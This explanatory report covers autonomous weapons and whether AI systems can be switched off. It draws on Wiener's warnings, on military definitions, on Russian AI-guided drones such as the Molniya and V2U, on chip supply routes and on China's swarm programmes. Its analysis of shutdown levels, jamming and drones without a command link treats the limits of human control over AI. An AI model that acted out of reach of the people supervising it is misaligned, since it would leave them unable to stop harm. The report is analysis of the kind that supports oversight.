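# Autonomous Weapons, Rival States and Whether Military and Civilian AI Can Be Shut Down

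## What is an autonomous weapon, and what does "pulling the plug" mean?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person activates it, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without anyone approving each attack. Simple kinds, such as land mines, are old. Autonomous weapons used to be a subject for military law, but drones with image-recognition software have made them part of the wider debate about dangerous artificial intelligence. An often repeated claim in that debate is that people can always switch an AI system off, whatever it does.

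One common reply is that no country will switch off its military AI first, because rivals such as China or Russia would keep theirs running. Another is that AI is now built into weapons, infrastructure and the economy, so there is no single plug to pull. Both replies, like the claim they answer, treat "AI" as one object. But a drone thirty seconds from its target, a warehouse full of such drones and a commercial chatbot would be switched off in very different ways and by different people.

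### Turing's power switch and Wiener's objection

The claim is nearly as old as the electronic computer. On 15 May 1951 the BBC's Third Programme broadcast *Can digital computers think?* (1951), a talk by the British mathematician Alan Turing. Near the end, Turing asked where people would stand if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do. He said people would feel greatly humbled as a species even if they kept the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments". He mentioned the switch only as a concession while making this point, and did not ask whether it would work. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* treats the remark as a joke with some common sense in it.

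Earlier in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing argued that people can give a machine orders without knowing what those orders will lead to, much as someone can plant a seed without understanding germination. If so, the person responsible for shutting the machine down may not know which moments are the strategic ones.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician whose book *Cybernetics* dealt with control and communication in animals and machines, built an argument on that gap. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the assumption that a machine's operation is "at any time open to human interference". Machines do some tasks far faster than people, so although people may in principle be able to understand anything a machine does, they can end up understanding it only after the machine has finished. Stopping a machine also depends on feedback, because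 a person has to see what is happening before acting on it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he receives no signals about his body's position. He warned that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

Speed is only part of the problem. In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day program the pushing of the button in a "push-button war". Their programmers would have to rely on war games, because getting enough experience from real war would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

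Wiener argued that even a working switch is not enough, because somebody also has to learn in time that they need it. The reply about rivals adds a condition he left aside, that whoever has the switch and the warning must also be willing to act.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which works to strengthen the law of armed conflict, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention (*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, 2026). After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure features of the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio signals. It strikes when the measurements match a "target profile", a generalised description such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. Users therefore do not choose, and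 probably will not know, which particular object or person will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

A weapon can meet this definition without using AI. Mines do, as do the automatic close-in weapons that shoot down incoming missiles and some loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area before diving on a target. The Israeli Harpy, which could find and destroy enemy radars by the early 1990s, arguably meets the Pentagon's definition as well, according to Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The ICRC reports that human operators supervise almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC also reports that many of these weapons are fixed in place and that armies typically use them against missiles, radars and warships. It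 is worried about the move toward AI in targeting, swarms, and mobile weapons that attack a wider range of targets.

Other bodies use similar definitions. The Pentagon's covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, refers to weapons that select and engage targets through sensor processing instead of human input. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) uses the phrase "identify, select, and engage". It is a provisional draft by the government experts who discuss these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW talks will run for at least two more years, A News reported in November 2026.

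Definitions of "autonomous weapon" nearly coincide at the core but differ at the edges, so Just Security is only partly right to conclude that the term has no settled meaning. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, while the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American practice, does not apply to them. It is harder to say what "selecting" a target means. The Pentagon classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. A person selected the group, but software would now do the searching, and the Pentagon has not drawn the line clearly enough to settle whether the drones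 may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

### One attack, four arrangements

Suppose an army wants to destroy an armoured vehicle behind a tree line with a small explosive drone.

Under remote control, a pilot watches video from the drone and steers it into the vehicle. The video and commands travel over a data link, which may be a radio or satellite connection or a thin fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone. As long as the link holds, the pilot chooses the target and can turn the drone away at the last moment. The enemy will try to break a radio link by jamming, which means transmitting so much noise on the frequencies the drone receives that it can no longer pick out the pilot's commands or its satellite navigation signal.

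Terminal guidance is one way to keep a drone attack going when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone's onboard computer keeps the camera on it and steers the last stretch. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition from the American company AeroVironment, could pursue a selected target this way after losing their connection. The ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous just because it can lock on to a pre-defined target, since a person still chose that target.

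A decision-support system is used earlier, at a headquarters. The software searches reconnaissance images, flags the vehicle and perhaps proposes which drone to send, and an officer approves or rejects the proposal. Any drone sent may be an ordinary remote-controlled one. The ICRC's definition also excludes decision-support systems.

The operator of an autonomous weapon, such as an attack drone, can send it towards an area before anyone has seen a particular target. The drone carries a profile of armoured vehicles, and its onboard computer compares the camera's images with that profile. If they match, the drone dives at the vehicle. Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian munition, the V2U, in roughly these terms.

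The four arrangements differ in who picks the target, but that often doesn't determine whether anyone can still call off the attack. A drone on terminal guidance that has lost its link to its operator can't be called back, even though a person chose its target. A ship's close-in gun is autonomous, but the sailor supervising it can cancel its attack. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore leave in service some weapons that operators can't call off, and it could remove some that they can stop quite easily.

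### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe a person's role by its place in the "loop" of finding, choosing and striking a target. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon cannot strike until someone approves. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can strike by itself while someone watches and can intervene. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody can intervene between activation and strike. Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous weapons, and "on the loop" to what it calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

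Whether a human is "in" or "on" the loop matters a great deal for shutdown. If the weapon needs a human's approval to attack, it won't attack when the link fails. If the operator only has a veto, the attack proceeds when the link fails unless the designers built in a rule against it. A supervisor with a veto therefore needs everything Wiener asked for: a view of what the machine is doing, enough time to judge it, and a command that gets through.

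The same hardware can often work in more than one of these modes. According to Just Security, the American company Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets by themselves and coordinate in swarms. Anduril has marketed them with an "operator on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each attack, which puts the human *in* the loop. Outsiders can rarely check which mode a weapon was in. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes.

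Policy can also change the setting. American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes future systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them, according to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

### Where the software runs

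Whether an autonomous weapon can be shut down, and from where, depends a good deal on where its software runs. A modern drone usually recognises images with a trained model, a program whose behaviour comes from millions of internal numbers called model weights. Its developers set the weights with an automatic process that adjusted them until the model gave the right outputs for a set of examples. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone who has the file and a suitable computer can run the model. Some developers publish the file, and their models are called open-weight models.

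A small model fits on a drone's onboard computer. The large models behind chatbots and many analysis tools usually run in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of specialised processors and the power and cooling equipment they need. Users reach these models over a network, and the operator can cut off their access. Closing a data centre would stop a chatbot that runs there, but it would not stop a drone that carries its own model.

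### Four levels of shutdown

"Pulling the plug" can therefore mean at least four things. The speeds below are rough estimates of what is possible in principle.

| Level | Who acts | On what | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a weapon | The operator, or a rule built into the weapon | One weapon or one attack already under way | Seconds to minutes |
| Withdrawing a system | A commander, defence ministry or government | A type of weapon or military software in every unit that has it | Hours to give the order, days to months to carry it out |
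| Switching off a service | The company or agency that runs the model | Users' access, or the computers themselves | Minutes to hours |
| General shutdown | Many operators and governments together | AI across companies or countries | Unknown; no one has ever done it |

Wiener's problem is most serious when stopping a weapon, because there may be less time than a person needs to react. Designers can partly address this with an abort rule that works without an operator or a communications link. The Department of Defense requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete an attack within the time and area their commanders intended. If they cannot, they must break off or get further input from an operator. Trained operators must also have clear procedures for deactivating system functions. The ICRC wants a treaty to require timely intervention and deactivation and, where necessary, self-destruction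 or self-neutralisation. Written requirements do not guarantee that a weapon will comply, and limits on time and area do not help if it picks the wrong target within them.

Withdrawing a system from service is slower than stopping a weapon in flight, but technically much easier. The obstacle is a government's willingness to do it, because taking a useful weapon away from its own troops in wartime, while the enemy keeps the equivalent, weakens them at the front. American policy does at least specify who decides whether a weapon enters service. For most new autonomous weapons, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve development, and a similar trio must approve fielding. Supervised systems for local defence against missiles and similar threats are exempt from that review. The Pentagon's ethical principles also call for the ability to disengage or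 deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour.

If a model runs only in its owner's data centres, the owner can shut it down by switching off the service, which is roughly what most people imagine by "pulling the plug". But no company can end access to an open-weight model that others have already downloaded, and an army that runs a model on its own computers may be able to keep using it without the supplier's. Even where a shutdown works, hospitals, banks or power companies may by then depend on the service, so switching it off could harm people who had no part in the decision.

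No one is naturally in charge of a general shutdown. It would require many separate operators, some in rival states, to shut down their systems at about the same time, and each would want evidence that the others had done so.

The answer to "can people switch it off?" may thus differ by level, and success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. For example, an army could have an abort command that works perfectly on every drone it owns and still refuse to withdraw any of them. The reply about rivals is a weak argument against aborting a single drone, but a strong one against withdrawing a system or a general shutdown. The reply about the missing plug applies mainly to services that others have copied or come to depend on.

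## What has Russia fielded?

Most of what outsiders know about Russian autonomous weapons comes from wreckage. Ukrainian investigators take apart drones that crashed or failed to explode and publish some of what they find. Russian manufacturers and military journals also make claims. Both sides have reasons to exaggerate, so this section grades the claims. A claim counts as *documented* if someone outside the two governments has checked the evidence, or if the Russian and Ukrainian accounts agree. It is *probable* if there is detailed physical evidence that only one side has examined, and *asserted* if it rests on someone's statement or on a guess about what the evidence means. The weapons are mostly cheap drones, very different from Perimeter, Russia's partly automatic system for ordering nuclear retaliation.

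### The strike on a petrol station

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, hit a wall and exploded, killing three civilians. The Russian investigative outlet The Insider names them as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), a New York Times investigation, cites Ukrainian officials and drone experts who say no pilot was steering the drone. Operators had programmed it to fly to that station, and its software then selected the exact target, most likely the propane tanks.

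The drone was a Molniya, a small fixed-wing aircraft made of foam and plywood. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, traces it to volunteers who built the first ones in garage workshops. Each reportedly cost about $300. The Russian state later paid for mass production, and its forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one model, the Molniya-2, in September 2025. The mass-produced versions have basic terminal guidance, in which the onboard computer follows a patch of contrast that the pilot marked, without identifying what the object is.

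The Zaporizhzhia drones had to manage without anyone marking a target. Going by the Ukrainian accounts and the way image recognition generally works, a flight goes roughly like this:

1. Before launch, the crew loads a route, pictures of the terrain along it and a recognition model. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that the model's training took place in virtual reality.
2. In flight, the autopilot estimates the drone's position from its speed, its heading and the time elapsed. Small errors add up, so the computer keeps comparing the camera's view with the stored pictures. When a river bend or a road junction matches, the computer corrects the estimate and the course. It needs no satellite signal for this.
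3. Near the petrol station, the recognition model starts searching. For each video frame it produces a list of rectangles, each with a label such as "propane tank" and a score for how well the contents fit the label. The software drops any rectangle that scores below a threshold.
4. Once a rectangle passes, the software treats it as the target. The autopilot steers to keep it in the middle of the picture while the drone dives, and repeats the correction many times a second until impact.

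The developers choose the threshold. Raising it makes the drone attack fewer wrong objects but also fly past more valid targets.

On 6 July the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the approach to its target tanks, hit the wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The immediate cause of the deaths was therefore bad flying, and the recognition software may have worked as its makers intended. Human pilots hit buildings too, but a pilot watching the video might have noticed the wall and the people.

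### How good is the evidence?

The argument that software picked the target has three parts, and they are not equally strong.

Investigators found no antennas on the drones. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, adds that the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. That makes remote control by radio very unlikely. But a drone flying to preset coordinates needs no antenna either, so the evidence doesn't show that software selected a target.

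The investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that can run image-recognition models in flight. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told the New York Times that the module "is the best proof" of Russian experiments with autonomous AI. In the study, she writes more cautiously that such components do not by themselves confirm autonomy. A drone could use the same computer only to navigate by matching terrain.

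The strongest evidence is the software. The module's contents were not encrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could look at the stored terrain images and at code that, they say, listed the kinds of object the drone should recognise and attack. Such a list is hard to explain if the drone was only flying to coordinates. But as far as published reports show, only Ukrainians have read the code.

Outside sources have confirmed only part of this account. Ukrainian officials showed New York Times reporters debris from two other drones that had failed to explode. The reporters photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed that they were Jetson Orins. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Russia's use of these computers in its attack drones is therefore documented, and some Molniyas probably select their own targets. The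 fatal drone was probably one of them, though this inference depends on its resemblance to the others.

Zaporizhzhia's defenders are treating the threat as real. Tom's Hardware reports that they have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition and hung about 240 miles of anti-drone netting.

Accounts differ on how autonomous the drone was. The city's air defence commander, Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, spoke of "Terminator", while Kushnikov called the drone a preprogrammed tool. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), by a weapons expert, calls this a "less comprehensive" form of autonomous targeting, since people had chosen the petrol station. That seems right, but the drone still counts as an autonomous weapon, though one limited to a very small search area, because nobody had marked the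 tanks themselves.

Bondar also called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. This seems inconsistent with her study three months earlier, in which she wrote that Russia kept deploying an autonomous drone "despite resulting civilian casualties". Perhaps she meant the first case with named victims and a forensic investigation.

Nobody outside Russia knows how many such Molniyas there are. Ukraine says the tests in Zaporizhzhia began in May 2026. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* cites Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises the Ukrainian government, who described a Molniya that carried only a camera and a computer. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* identifies the computer in an antenna-less Molniya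 as a FlyCore FC-202 board, not a Jetson. Either Russia is trying out more than one computer or somebody misidentified a part. Both outlets say Russia has used the variant widely around Zaporizhzhia, but Beskrestnov says both armies are in the early stages of combat testing. Because the claim of wide use is only an assertion, it is safer to rely on Salon's estimate that AI drones of all kinds are a small percentage of the millions deployed.

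### The V2U

Before the Molniya, Russia tried self-targeting on a rarer drone, the V2U, which carries up to three kilograms of explosive over 40 to 60 kilometres. Tom's Hardware dates its first combat use to February 2025. Beskrestnov thinks Russia has been using the V2U to train the neural network it is now moving to the Molniya. If he is right, the Zaporizhzhia strike marks the software's move from a test drone to a mass-produced one.

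Bondar concludes that with the V2U Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", mainly because the hardware changed. V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had LTE modems, which connect to mobile phone networks, so an operator could have been in contact with them. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other outside link, but they carried a Jetson Orin computer and reportedly ran YOLOv5, a widely used object-recognition model. That makes a decent case for autonomy, since no one could have approved the attack and the onboard software could pick a target.

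Bondar also relies on the drones' behavior, which is weaker evidence. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a crowd of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. She takes this as a sign of autonomous target selection and even of group decisions. But some V2Us still had modems after this incident, so an operator may have told these seven to turn. The evidence for autonomy is considerably stronger for late 2025 than for May.

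It is even harder to judge whether the drones swarm. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), a report for the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, cites a Ukrainian expert who saw six drones with wings of different colours on 18 May 2025. The description closely matches the V2U. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in test groups of two to six. Bondar suggests that they recognise one another by their wing markings and fly at staggered heights to stay in view, and that if air defences shoot one down, the others take evasive action and regroup. A swarm that coordinated by sight would have no radio traffic to jam, but Bondar says her account is an inference she can't confirm.

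The two studies disagree on how the software identifies targets. Bondar writes that it uses contrast, shape and motion and does not classify objects by meaning, while Stepanenko reports that the drone classifies its targets, as YOLOv5 is built to do. The later V2Us are probably fully autonomous, and they are claimed to swarm visually.

### Machine vision on the Lancet and the Geran

The Lancet, a loitering munition made by the Russian company ZALA Aero, costs an estimated $50,000. Russia began using versions with machine vision in the second half of 2023, according to Stepanenko. The feature worked unevenly. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet locks onto an armoured vehicle, swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. One Lancet operator said in an interview that he can switch on an AI aid called "Ira" in the final approach. Bondar links this aid to IRRA, software that ZALA Aero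 sells for tasks such as inspecting pipelines and spotting fires.

This is terminal guidance, and public footage documents it. There is much less evidence that the Lancet does more, and its autonomous target selection is at best asserted. Usually a reconnaissance drone finds the target, and the crew at a ground station selects it and sends the coordinates to the Lancet. ZALA Aero has credited the Lancet with hitting fast Ukrainian drone boats, which might suggest that software was in control by the end of the flight, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the video told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a person steering.

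The Geran is a much larger, long-range attack drone that Russia developed from the Iranian Shahed-136 and launches at Ukrainian cities. Salon reports that some Gerans have a seeker that lets the onboard computer guide the last phase of flight, and Beskrestnov has described a "Geran Seeker" that recognises targets automatically. A Ukrainian general reported a Jetson Orin in another upgraded model, the MS001, and the Ukrainian database of recovered parts that Bondar analysed lists a Jetson Orin from a Shahed-136 too. Some Gerans probably have machine vision, but it is unclear how much of the target selection it does.

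Precise hits are poor evidence that a drone was guided by AI. On 29 September 2026 Russia released video of a drone striking the Inkom business centre in Kyiv, a city full of jamming equipment. Moroziuk (2026) reports in *'Very difficult to defeat'* that a person was flying the drone. Many Gerans now carry radios that form a mesh network, in which each aircraft passes the signal to the next, so an operator can stay in contact far beyond the range of a single radio. During the Inkom strike a second drone circled at nearly three kilometres, relaying the signal and filming. Russia's video and Ukraine's explanation both indicate that an operator had control, so remote piloting over Kyiv counts as documented.

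Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, says Russia also attacks Kyiv with AI-equipped Gerans. UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) relayed his remarks from the BBC in December. He may well be right about other Gerans, or about the final seconds of an attack that a person directs.

### The claim about Geran swarms

The boldest Russian claim comes from a July article in *Military Thought*, a journal of the Russian defence ministry. According to VPK.name (2026), the article stated that autonomous swarms of 20 to 30 Geran-2 drones had appeared in February 2026, with AI assigning the drones roles as scouts, decoys and attackers. The swarms supposedly overloaded Ukrainian air defences by 300 to 400 per cent.

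The overload is plausible, but it is weak evidence of AI coordination. If 20 to 30 drones were several times more than the defenders could handle, the defenders could handle roughly four to ten at once. Any 20 to 30 drones arriving together would have overwhelmed them, however the attack was coordinated. Planners can also assign roles before take-off by mixing cheap decoys with armed drones, as Russia routinely does. LB.ua's *Війна безпілотних систем* (2026) counts 10,946 propeller-driven attack drones and decoys and 9,458 jet-powered drones over Ukraine in autumn 2026, more than 200 a day. Ukraine shot down about 80 per cent of the propeller-driven ones and 60 to 70 per cent of the jets. With this many drones, a defence can run short of interceptors even if they don't swarm.

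Drones in a real swarm would share information and divide tasks in flight. The mesh network could carry the information, but so far reports describe people controlling the drones. Bondar looked for swarms from another Russian company, Kronshtadt, which has promoted them since 2021 and planned a jet that would direct up to ten small drones. She found no sign that it had fielded any, and her Ukrainian military contacts had seen none in use. She argues that Russia readily sends half-finished systems into combat, so it would probably have used Kronshtadt's swarms if it had them. That is a reasonable argument, but Kronshtadt's failure doesn't rule out success with the Geran.

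Stepanenko judged in June 2025 that neither army had used AI drones at scale. That is too early to refute a claim about February 2026, and the Molniya tests have since made it partly out of date. Lee's remarks are recent enough to count, since he still said in December 2026 that automatic target recognition makes a significant number of errors. Swarms can do some things without good recognition, such as spreading out or taking turns, but a scout drone that misidentifies targets would mislead all the others. The claim about Geran swarms remains unproven until someone publishes intercepted traffic, recovered code or other evidence that can distinguish a swarm from drones that are merely flying together.

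### Why jamming pushes Russia towards autonomy

Russia has a practical reason to want drones that work autonomously, since Ukraine jams both radio links and satellite navigation. The best figures on how much this matters come from the Ukrainian side, which faces the same problem from Russian jamming. CSIS interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, summarised in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026), put the hit rate of small piloted drones at 10 to 20 per cent without terminal guidance and 70 to 80 per cent with it. With guidance, the attacker needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These are estimates from people who use or sell the equipment, but the incentive would be strong even if the estimates were off by half.

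Terminal guidance protects a drone from jamming only at the end of its flight. Before then, a pilot still has to get the drone close enough to mark a target, and jamming can stop it. An autonomous drone has no command link to lose at any stage. It is also harder to detect, because many Ukrainian detectors work by picking up radio signals and it sends none. Pilots, who have become prime targets, don't have to stay within range of it. But without a command link, the drone's own side can't call off an attack.

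So far, autonomy has not been the main way round jamming. In 2024 both armies turned to drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, partly because machine vision wasn't good enough yet. The cable is immune to jamming, but its weight reduces the drone's range and the amount of explosive it can carry. For long-range drones Russia used Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, until SpaceX blocked unauthorised Russian terminals in early February 2026. Within months Russia had replaced them with mesh radios, which have their own limits but worked well enough to hit an office building in Kyiv.

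Russia and Ukraine also keep countering each other's changes in navigation. Laichter (2026), in *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones*, describes a Ukrainian laboratory that in October found a magnetometer in a Geran. The device measures the Earth's magnetic field and might keep a drone on course without satellites, although the researchers don't yet know whether Russia can use it at scale. They estimate that they need four to six months to develop a countermeasure, while Russia can change the drones again after two or three. At that pace Russia can try several fixes at once, including link-free drones, and mass-produce whichever keeps working, without having to commit itself to full autonomy. Lee expects Russia to build more Gerans and cheap cruise missiles in 2027 and to put AI in them.

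### How civilian chips reach Russian drones

Ukrainian investigators have linked Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and cameras, to four Russian weapon families: the V2U, the MS001, the Molniya and the S-71M cruise missile. Nvidia sells the module to students, developers and start-ups, but not in Russia. The one in the S-71M was made in March 2025, according to The Insider, long after Western countries imposed sweeping export restrictions on Russia. Variants start at $249, which is cheap for a weapon part but nearly as much as the whole original Molniya reportedly cost. That may be one reason Russia hasn't put one in every drone.

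The modules reach Russia because so many people can buy and resell them. Tom's Hardware reports that American export controls cover the large AI chips in data centres but not these small modules. Nvidia says that many resellers sell them second-hand and that it can't track them after a sale. American officials regard China and Hong Kong as major transshipment points for restricted technology, and Ukraine says that about 60 per cent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China.

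In recovered Russian drones, Bondar counted 705 processors, memory units and sensors that could support AI. Companies with headquarters in the United States had made about 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory, while Chinese companies had made less than 9 per cent of the total. These results are compatible with the earlier figures, which concern the route a part took rather than who designed or made it. Bondar's count includes every processor that could in theory run AI, so it measures Russia's dependence on foreign electronics better than its progress in autonomy.

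There is documented evidence that Western civilian chips reach Russian weapons, but the exact routes are only probable. Tighter controls on resellers could make the modules more expensive and harder to get, which matters for a drone whose main advantage is its low price. The controls would not affect the software, because YOLOv5 is free to download. Bondar finds that Russia also builds its larger military and government applications on open-weight models, including Llama and Mistral from Western developers and Qwen and DeepSeek from China.

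## What is China building?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, has not fought a war since the late 1970s, so nobody can take apart its drones on a battlefield, as Ukrainian investigators do with Russian ones. Outsiders have to work from what China broadcasts and publishes. State television footage of drones taking off from trucks and flying in formation is good evidence that a system exists and has worked at least once, in conditions its owner chose. Procurement requests and patents show what the army would like to have and what its engineers are working on. Analysts abroad infer the rest, but large gaps remain. The experts in Euronews' *‘AI is the key to global power status’* (2026) consider the extent of China's military AI unclear despite the public displays.

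### Three stages of modernisation

Chinese leaders divide the modernisation of their armed forces into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation provides modern ships, tanks and aircraft. Informatisation connects them through sensors, data links and shared networks. Intelligentisation, an awkward translation of the Chinese term, adds AI that automates operations and supports decisions. For a battery of anti-ship missiles, the first stage is buying the missiles and the trucks that carry them. In the second, a satellite that spots a ship can send the ship's position straight to the battery. In the third, software combines reports from satellites, drones and sonar, identifies the ship and proposes which battery should fire, and at the extreme it could also give the order.

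According to *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article by three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), China has made significant progress on the first two stages and is now urgently pushing the third. Chinese strategists expect future wars to be contests between networks, in which each side tries to paralyse the other's command centres, supply hubs and weapons. They want AI because it could find the weak points in an enemy's network and speed up decisions about strikes.

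On 30 July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that the armed forces should make more use of "unmanned intelligent technologies". The aim, according to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026), is to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". Xi also wants the PLA to meet its goals for 2027, the centenary of its founding. His instructions don't call for any particular weapon, and "unmanned" does not necessarily mean autonomous, since remotely controlled drones are unmanned too. The word "gradually" suggests that the leadership regards the third stage as far from finished.

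### What the PLA has asked companies to supply

The PLA's requests to companies are much more specific. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests for proposals (public notices inviting companies to bid for a project) that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers picked these out of a larger collection of procurement documents using keywords and one of OpenAI's language models, which also translated the texts into English. They then read a large subset themselves and consulted the Chinese originals.

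Most of the requests about targeting concerned finding, identifying and tracking targets. The PLA wanted software to recognise submarines from sonar recordings, spot camouflaged soldiers and combine satellite, radar and video images of the same object. Some projects were for the weapons themselves, such as helping missiles tell a target from background clutter or improving how torpedoes home in. Other requests were for software that predicts political unrest from news and social media. Another was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and others were for networks that would let different kinds of unmanned vehicles in a swarm share data.

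Much of this is decision support or better terminal guidance. The study contains less about autonomous weapons, partly because it leaves most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to a later report.

A request is also only the first step, and a project can fail at any later one. Companies have to bid, the PLA has to pick one, and the winner has to build something that works. The PLA then has to test it, order it in quantity and train troops to use it. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. Most budgets were small and deadlines were often only three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was paying for prototypes and expected some to fail. The researchers could not establish which projects succeeded or whether the PLA adopted the results.

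Some requests may never have been realistic. The Wall Street Journal's *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes* (January 2026) describes a 2024 tender for a mobile propaganda unit that would generate fake videos and project them onto buildings by laser. The tender also asked for robot dogs, reconnaissance drones and an unmanned vehicle that would blast people with sound almost loud enough to rupture their eardrums. Sam Bresnick, one of the CSET researchers, said it read like a "fever dream" of Chinese ambitions for military AI.

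The study has two further weaknesses. The Chinese term it translates as "target detection" can also mean ordinary object detection, which the authors acknowledge for some of the space projects, and they tended to include requests whose use of AI was unclear. Other researchers also can't easily check the quotations, because the requests have disappeared from the internet and the study omits citations to individual documents because they are sensitive.

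Contract awards are one step closer to real equipment because they show that the PLA found a supplier and agreed to pay, although the product may still not work. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) used 2,857 award notices from the same two years.

In *China's AI Arsenal*, the CSET researchers nevertheless write that the PLA "is delivering". Their first example is a swarm that can identify, track and jointly attack an enemy, but they say the PLA is still developing it. Their documents are strong evidence that the PLA is experimenting widely and quickly, but only weakly support the claim that its units have the resulting systems.

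### Hawks against doves

Chinese defence companies and universities with military ties have obtained hundreds of patents on swarm intelligence in recent years, according to The Wall Street Journal. In the best-known example, engineers at Beihang University wanted to simulate fights between two groups of drones. They observed how hawks select their prey and trained the defending drones to single out the most vulnerable attacker. The attacking drones learned to dodge them as doves do. In a test of five against five, the defending drones destroyed all the attackers in 5.3 seconds. The engineers received a patent in April 2024.

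That is roughly one kill per second. If a real fight went that fast, nobody could approve each attack, and even a person with a veto would struggle to use it. But the fight took place in a simulation, the same researchers trained both sides, and the 5.3-second result comes from one set-up. A patent also doesn't require proof that the idea works in combat.

Justin Bradley, an aerospace engineer at North Carolina State University, told the newspaper that the simulation was a relatively minor advance, though he thought it modelled real drone flight better than other animal-inspired work, much of which assumes simpler movements. Chinese researchers have also borrowed from ants, sheep, coyotes and whales, mostly for theoretical improvements. Getting such algorithms to work on real aircraft is harder. Engineers need enough data to train the recognition models, and they have to combine a model that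 learned its behaviour with hand-written control software. Bradley warns that adding one to the other does not make the whole drone reliable.

### Swarms on state television

China has publicly demonstrated some drone swarms. In 2024 the state broadcaster CCTV released footage of Swarm 1, a truck that can launch up to 48 small fixed-wing drones. CCTV claimed that several trucks together could launch up to 200 drones, which would then split up for reconnaissance, strikes and deception.

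A later broadcast showed one operator controlling more than 200 drones, according to Al Bayan, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology supervised the trial. Five Swarm 1 trucks carry 240 drones in total, which would be enough for the trial. Al Bayan also describes a newer version, Swarm II, whose drones can fly at 100 kilometres per hour for more than an hour and carry cameras, munitions or radio relays.

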